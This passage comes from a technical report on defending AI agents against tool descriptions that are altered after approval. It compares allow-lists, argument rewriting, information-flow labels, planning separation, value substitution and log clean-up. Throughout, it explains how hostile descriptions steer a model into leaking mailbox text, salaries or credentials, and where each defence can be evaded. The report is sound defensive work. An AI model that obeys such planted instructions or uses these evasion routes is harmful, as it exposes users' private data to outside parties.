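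| Defence | New description | New code | New endpoint | New default |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pinning the full definition | Asks again | Misses it | Asks only if the pin includes the address | Asks if the default is in the definition |
| Pinning the package and host | Asks if the text is in an installed package | Asks for installed packages, not remote servers | Asks again | Same as for code |
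| *SchemaCaps* rule | Misses it | Misses it | Asks if the launch command or server name changes | Asks if the default is in the input schema |
| ETDI | Rejects unsigned text and asks about signed changes | Asks only if the signed API contract changes | Misses a host that copies the signed text | Asks if the default is in the definition |
| Registry versioning, as proposed | Shows the change if the provider submits it | Misses it | Asks again | Shows it if the definition includes it |
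| Kim and Kang's method | Ties waiting calls to the wording the model read | Blocks waiting calls from unreviewed releases | Allows only registered servers | Blocks waiting calls whose effect would no longer be permitted |
| *ProbeID* | Misses it | Detects it if a test answer changes | Detects it if the new server answers differently | Detects it if a test relies on the default |
| *TRUSTDESC* | Replaces the provider's text | Describes the code but does not block it | Misses it | May describe it, but does not block it |
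| Text scanning | Caught 20 of 45 attack scenarios | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |

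## Limiting the exposure when a change gets through

Suppose an administrator reads the notes tool's second description, thinks source passages sound useful, and approves it. Pinning now protects the new wording. The model will request passages on every call, and the server will return them. The client can still discard part of each result and refuse to send data to some destinations, and the team can set up logs that make a later clean-up possible.

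### Accepting only the agreed output

The simplest limit is an allow-list. When the user approves a tool, the client stores the names of the fields the tool may return and a maximum length for each. It drops anything else the tool returns before the result reaches the model, the log or the cache.

Suppose the team agreed to one field, a summary of up to 600 characters. After the rewording, the client would handle a result like this:

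| Part of the result | What the client does |
| --- | --- |
| Summary, 320 characters | Keeps it |
| Passages | Drops the field |
| Speakers | Drops the field |
| Text copy of the whole result | Replaces it with the summary |

According to the Model Context Protocol's tools page, a tool that returns structured data should also return the same data as text, so that older software can read it. A filter that cleaned only the named fields would leave the salary range in that text copy. Results can also contain images, audio, and linked or embedded documents, and a tool can put text in an error message, which clients should pass to the model. The safest approach is to discard the text copy and all this other content, then write new text from the accepted fields.

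MCP's optional output schema, which describes the structure of a tool's results, helps limit the exposure. A server that provides one must follow it, and clients should check that it does. But the provider writes the schema and can change it along with the description, so the client has to keep the version from when the tool was approved.

A schema can also be too loose. A Model Context Protocol proposal allows a schema to describe any JSON value, including a single string, which could hold any text. JSON Schema, the standard language for these schemas, also permits unlisted fields unless the schema's author forbids them. The weather example on the tools page lists temperature, conditions and humidity but doesn't forbid other fields, so a result with a fourth field would pass validation.

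Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, recommend checking tool outputs for unexpected fields, wrong data types and oversized strings in order to catch planted instructions. They do not test the check.

The allow-list fails when a server puts extra data inside a permitted field. A hostile server can write the salary range into the summary, and the response will still have the right field at an acceptable length. The cap slows the leak but does not stop it. At 200 calls a day, a 600-character field can carry up to 200 × 600 = 120,000 characters a day, or about 20,000 words. The allow-list works much better against a change by an honest maintainer, who would probably put the passages in a new field with a sensible name, which the allow-list would block.

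### Trimming the arguments

An output filter doesn't limit the data the model sends to the tool. For *ToolMinimize*, Li and Xu (2026) built software that rewrites a tool call's arguments before they are sent. It can delete a value, make it less specific, replace it with an invented one or shorten it.

In a first test, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B received 20 everyday requests. Depending on the model, 81% to 88% of the tool calls included sensitive data that the tool did not need. With explicit instructions to minimise such data, the share was still 36% to 76%.

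To measure the improvement from rewriting, Li and Xu give each call a privacy cost:

privacy cost = sum over sensitive items of (sensitivity × exposure × necessity)

Sensitivity runs from 1 to 4. Exposure runs from 0.2 for a tool on the user's own device to 1 for an outside company with no data agreement. The last factor is 0 if the tool needs the item and 1 if it doesn't. In the paper's example, a user asks about the weather near a cancer hospital, and the model sends the hospital's name and full address to an outside weather service. The name scores 4, and the street address and postcode score 3 each, for a total of 10. Sending "New York, NY" instead reduces the total to 0, and the weather service still works.

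Over 307 live calls, rewriting reduced the total cost by 81.2% to 92.0%, depending on the model, and every call kept valid arguments.

These figures are weak evidence of protection against a hostile provider, because the study excludes prompt injection and the provider's own schema helps determine what counts as necessary. ToolMinimize treats required fields as necessary if the schema has no special annotations. So if the notes tool's contents parameter is required, and a later description leads the model to fill it with text from the user's mailbox, that text would add nothing to the privacy cost. ToolMinimize does check required text fields for the most sensitive kinds of data, and it flags schemas that mark every field as necessary. But its standard detector found only 43% of direct identifiers such as phone numbers and email addresses.

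### Following the data with labels

Allow-lists and argument filters look at one call at a time. Information-flow control attaches a restriction to the data and keeps it there as the data moves from tool to tool. For the notes from Tuesday's meeting, it would work like this:

1. When the agent opens the notes, the software labels the text with the four people who can open the folder.
2. Anything the agent writes from the notes inherits the label. If a report also draws on a budget that only two of the four can open, only those two may receive the report.
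3. Before a call sends text anywhere, ordinary code compares the label with the destination. The company-wide ticket system has readers outside the permitted group, so the code refuses the call.

In symbols, with R(x) as the set of people allowed to read x:

R(report) = R(notes) ∩ R(budget)

The code allows a tool call only if every recipient is permitted to read the text being sent. This check runs outside the model, so it still applies when a hostile tool description has persuaded the model to make the call.

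*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, September 2026) applied this approach to personal assistants. Its system, FlowSeal, takes its labels from existing information such as document permissions and email senders. Once the agent has read a protected record, FlowSeal treats everything the agent writes as possibly derived from that record. Applied strictly, this rule would block almost every message to an outsider, so a second model, which does not see the agent's conversation, compares the proposed text with the protected records and returns only "safe" or "blocked".

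In the tests, an outsider tried to get private information from the agent without asking for it directly. In one attack, the outsider shared a document with a blank section and invited the agent to fill it in. The table compares FlowSeal with three earlier defences:

| Defence | Private items leaked in the shared-document attack | Harmless tasks completed | Private items shared when the owner would consent |
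| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instructions to check for consent | 31.8% | 75.9% | 63.2% |
| Instructions with a fixed order of checks | 52.2% | 44.7% | 66.6% |
| A model that filters outgoing text | 62.2% | 25.1% | 85.6% |
| FlowSeal | 0.5% | 72.4% | 32.7% |

With FlowSeal in place, the attacks each leaked between 0% and 3.3% of the private items. In a small trial on real Gmail and Notion accounts, an attack that leaked 34.7% of the items under another defence leaked none under FlowSeal.

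FlowSeal's 72.4% completion rate, which suggests little loss of usefulness, was measured on tasks that required no private information. When sharing was the correct outcome and the data's owner was willing to consent, about two-thirds of the items did not get through. Shim and colleagues found that the agent asked for consent less often under FlowSeal. With the notes tool, a manager entitled to the source passages might often not receive them.

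The results also depend heavily on the second model. When the researchers replaced it with a rule that blocked all text for unknown recipients, the agent completed no harmless tasks. Letting all such text through instead raised leakage in the shared-document attack to 24.9%.

The study assumes honest tools with unaltered descriptions, so it is an inference that FlowSeal could be used against a rug pull, and FlowSeal would need at least two changes. It checks calls that write or share data before they run, but it lets calls that read data run and then scans the results. The notes tool looks like one that only reads data, yet its arguments go to its provider. FlowSeal would therefore have to treat every call to a remote server as sending data to whoever runs that server. Its handling of trusted recipients would also have to change, because the formal rules always permit writes to a recipient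 on the trusted list. A team that listed the notes tool's provider so that it could process meeting notes might let it receive mailbox text too.

### Trust labels for individual fields

FlowSeal's labels limit who may receive data, while those in *Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) limit which data may influence an action. The paper's system, ARM, has five levels of trust, with tool descriptions at the bottom and the developer's standing instructions at the top. Anything that draws on several sources gets the lowest of their trust levels.

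The labels can apply to single fields. In Chinaei's April paper, a contact record contains a name the company trusts and an email address supplied by an outsider. ARM allows the agent to use the name but blocks it from sending a message to the address. If the whole record had one label, ARM would have to treat both fields the same way.

Someone has to set these labels by hand, and a field without a label inherits the label of the whole result. If the notes tool started returning passages, the new field would be as trusted as the summary until someone noticed it. Giving unknown fields the lowest level by default would be safer.

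ARM can also miss the influence of a changed tool description. It ranks these descriptions lowest in trust, but its record of what influenced a call contains only earlier calls, their results and refusals. If a hostile description leads the model to make a call that uses no earlier result, ARM gives that call the highest level of trust.

ARM's fixed length limits might catch some of these calls. ARM blocks any text argument over 10,000 characters, and any optional one over 50. An email copied from the user's mailbox would usually exceed the 50-character limit, but "The decisions, with source passages" is only 35 characters long and would pass. ARM also blocks calls to a tool whose input schema has changed, but it does not check the description.

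There is little evidence of how well ARM works. It blocked all three attacks that Chinaei constructed, each in less than a millisecond, while a simpler version that only looked for earlier appearances of the same text missed all three. Chinaei did not measure a leakage rate or how many useful tasks ARM would prevent. Some false alarms are likely, because ARM also blocks the next call after any refusal. It does this because a refusal can itself reveal something, such as the existence of a protected file, which the agent might then pass on.

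### Planning apart from untrusted descriptions

*Think Twice Before You Act* proposes Tool-Guard, a defence that controls which tool descriptions the model reads together. All tools start in one list. Whenever the model proposes a call, another model checks whether the tool suits the task and whether the arguments come from the user's request or earlier results. If either check fails, Tool-Guard moves that tool to a second list and has the model plan again, separately for each list.

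Suppose a calendar tool's description contains a malicious instruction to email the user's appointments to a stranger. The model proposes the email, and the check fails because the address appears nowhere in the user's request or in earlier results. The email tool then moves to the second list, where the model can still use it, but without the calendar tool's description in its context.

The researchers tested Tool-Guard on 97 office, banking and travel tasks. With GPT-4o, the attack success rate fell from 43.3% to 2.1%. Completion of harmless tasks fell from 76.3% to 72.2%, a loss of four tasks, which is within the variation between repeated runs. With four other models from 2024 and 2025, attacks succeeded at most 1% of the time. In tests with GPT-4o-mini, Tool-Guard used about one and a half times as much text and took 3.7 times as long as an undefended agent.

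Separating the two lists mainly preserves usefulness. When the researchers kept the checks but removed the lists, the attack rate stayed at 2.1%, but the agent completed only 55.7% of harmless tasks. Even the full system refused some reasonable requests. In one case, a user asked the agent to summarize an article from a chat channel and send the summary to a colleague, which resembled the attacker's goal of forwarding messages.

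Tool-Guard is designed for attacks in which one tool's description affects another tool. It would not stop the notes tool from adding extra data to its own output, because a tool and its description are always in the same list. The check on whether a tool suits the task probably wouldn't help either. According to the paper's analysis, poisoned descriptions stay out of the checks, but the published instructions for this check include the description of the tool under review. A notes tool would look suitable if its description presented returning source passages as part of its job.

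### Replacing private values before they leave the machine

*SlotGuard* (Xia and Park, 2026) limits the data that reaches a different recipient, the company that runs the language model. A coding agent on a user's computer normally sends that company a growing transcript of everything its tools return, including file paths and passwords. SlotGuard replaces those values on the user's machine before the agent sends the transcript, and keeps a private table for restoring them.

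SlotGuard replaces each value with one that keeps the parts the model needs, because a blank or a generic label would protect the value but leave the model unable to work. In the path to a PDF about a planned layoff, for example, it replaces the user's name, the company and the file name but keeps the "legal" folder and the .pdf extension. A fake password has the same format as the real one. When the model's next command uses a replacement, SlotGuard restores the real value before the command runs locally.

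In their July study, Xia and Park planted 852 credentials in 200 sessions. SlotGuard leaked none of them. Labelled placeholders leaked 23.5%, because an observer could reassemble credentials whose parts appeared in different places. On 200 short tasks, agents using SlotGuard succeeded 89.5% to 100% of the time, depending on the model, which was close to their results with the original text. With generic redaction, they succeeded on 2.5%.

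The study used synthetic sessions. SlotGuard would protect only some of what a hostile notes tool exposes. It could stop a password in the meeting notes from reaching the model provider's records, but its fast rules would probably miss the salary range, which is ordinary prose. It also trusts local tools. If a hostile description caused the model to pass the password to a tool on the user's computer, SlotGuard would restore the real password just before the tool received it. Xia and Park say it cannot stop theft driven by prompt injection.

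### Checking what logs and caches keep

Some data will get past these limits, so the team also needs to know what its storage contains. In their position paper, Zhang and colleagues recommend tracking redaction coverage, the share of sensitive fields that the software masks before it writes them to storage:

redaction coverage = sensitive fields masked ÷ fields labelled sensitive

Coverage would fall if the filter broke, but it might not fall after a rug pull. Suppose the log's rules label two fields as sensitive, the user's email address and an access token, and the filter masks both, so coverage is 100%. After the notes tool's description is reworded, the log also receives passages and speakers without labels. The calculation omits these fields and still gives 100%. True coverage is 50%, because the filter masks only two of the four sensitive fields. Filters that rely on field names have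 the same weakness. The remedy is to have someone regularly read a sample of log entries.

The team could make this easier by putting an invented salary in the notes of a test meeting, asking the tool each day for that meeting's decisions, and searching the logs for the figure. If the figure first appears after months of ordinary summaries, the tool is probably returning more data than before. Zhang and colleagues propose similar markers, called canary tokens, to detect data crossing between customers' sessions. Their use for detecting a change in a tool's output is this report's inference. The test would work whether the provider had changed the description or only the code, unless the server detected it.

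The same paper recommends scanning caches regularly for secrets such as access keys and card numbers. Such a scan would miss the salary range but find credentials, which can do damage well beyond the meeting notes. The paper also recommends flagging any cached answer that goes to a customer or session other than the one that created it, and watching for staff who repeatedly look up a particular person's tool calls. It reports no data on how well any of these measures work.

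### Cleaning up with the definition's hash

After an incident, someone has to work out which records are affected. In the earlier example, the 90-day log would hold 18,000 results from the notes tool, including the 2,000 widened ones. If every entry included a hash of the tool definition given to the model, one search would separate those 2,000 from the rest.

Dates alone would be less reliable, because clients pick up a new definition at different times and some keep the old one in a cache. The parts of this procedure have different levels of support:

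| Step | Basis |
| --- | --- |
| Track redaction coverage, scan caches and monitor who reads logs | Published proposals from Zhang and colleagues, without tests |
| Make changes to the log detectable | Part of Chinaei's prototype |
| Store a definition's hash with each decision about a tool | Assay's published plan |
| Store the hash with every log and cache entry | Inference |
| Find and delete affected copies by hash | Inference |
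| Replace exposed credentials | Postmark's advice to users after its incident; using the hash to find them is an inference |

For the search to work, each entry needs the hashes of all the definitions in the model's context, not just the hash for the tool that the model called. In the WhatsApp demonstration, the attack sent the stolen chats through a legitimate tool whose definition never changed, so an entry with only that tool's hash would show no change. A single hash of the whole tool list would be enough if the client also kept a record of what each list contained.

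Suppose a cache stores an answer produced under the hostile description and serves it to another user a week later, after the repair. The new log entry would normally record the current description's hash, so a search for the hostile description's hash would miss it. The cache therefore has to store the original hash with the answer and pass it to the log.

Once the team has removed the hostile definition from every client and cached tool list, it could proceed in this order:

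1. Search the logs, traces and caches for the hostile hash, and restrict access to everything found.
2. List the credentials in those records and replace them immediately. Deleting the records would not help if an attacker had already copied a password.
3. Use the trace identifiers from Model Context Protocol's July revision to find entries for the same calls in other services' logs.
4. Keep whatever the investigation needs in separate, restricted storage, and delete the other copies, including those in backups.
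5. Search again, this time for distinctive phrases from the exposed passages, to find copies that lost their hash.

Deleting sensitive text from a log can conflict with protecting the log from tampering. In ARM's log, each entry contains a hash of the previous one, so removing an entry breaks the chain. A team could instead store the sensitive text separately and put only its hash in the chain, then delete the text later and leave the log intact. Someone could still guess a short value, such as a salary, and check the guess against the hash. To prevent this, the software should add random characters to the text before hashing it, and delete those characters along with the text.

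The hash cannot help if the provider changed only the code, so the team would have to search by package version or, for a remote server, by date. Most forwarded copies and long-term memory entries would have no hash. For the 300 forwarded copies in the earlier example, the team could at least use the affected log entries to find out which users to contact.
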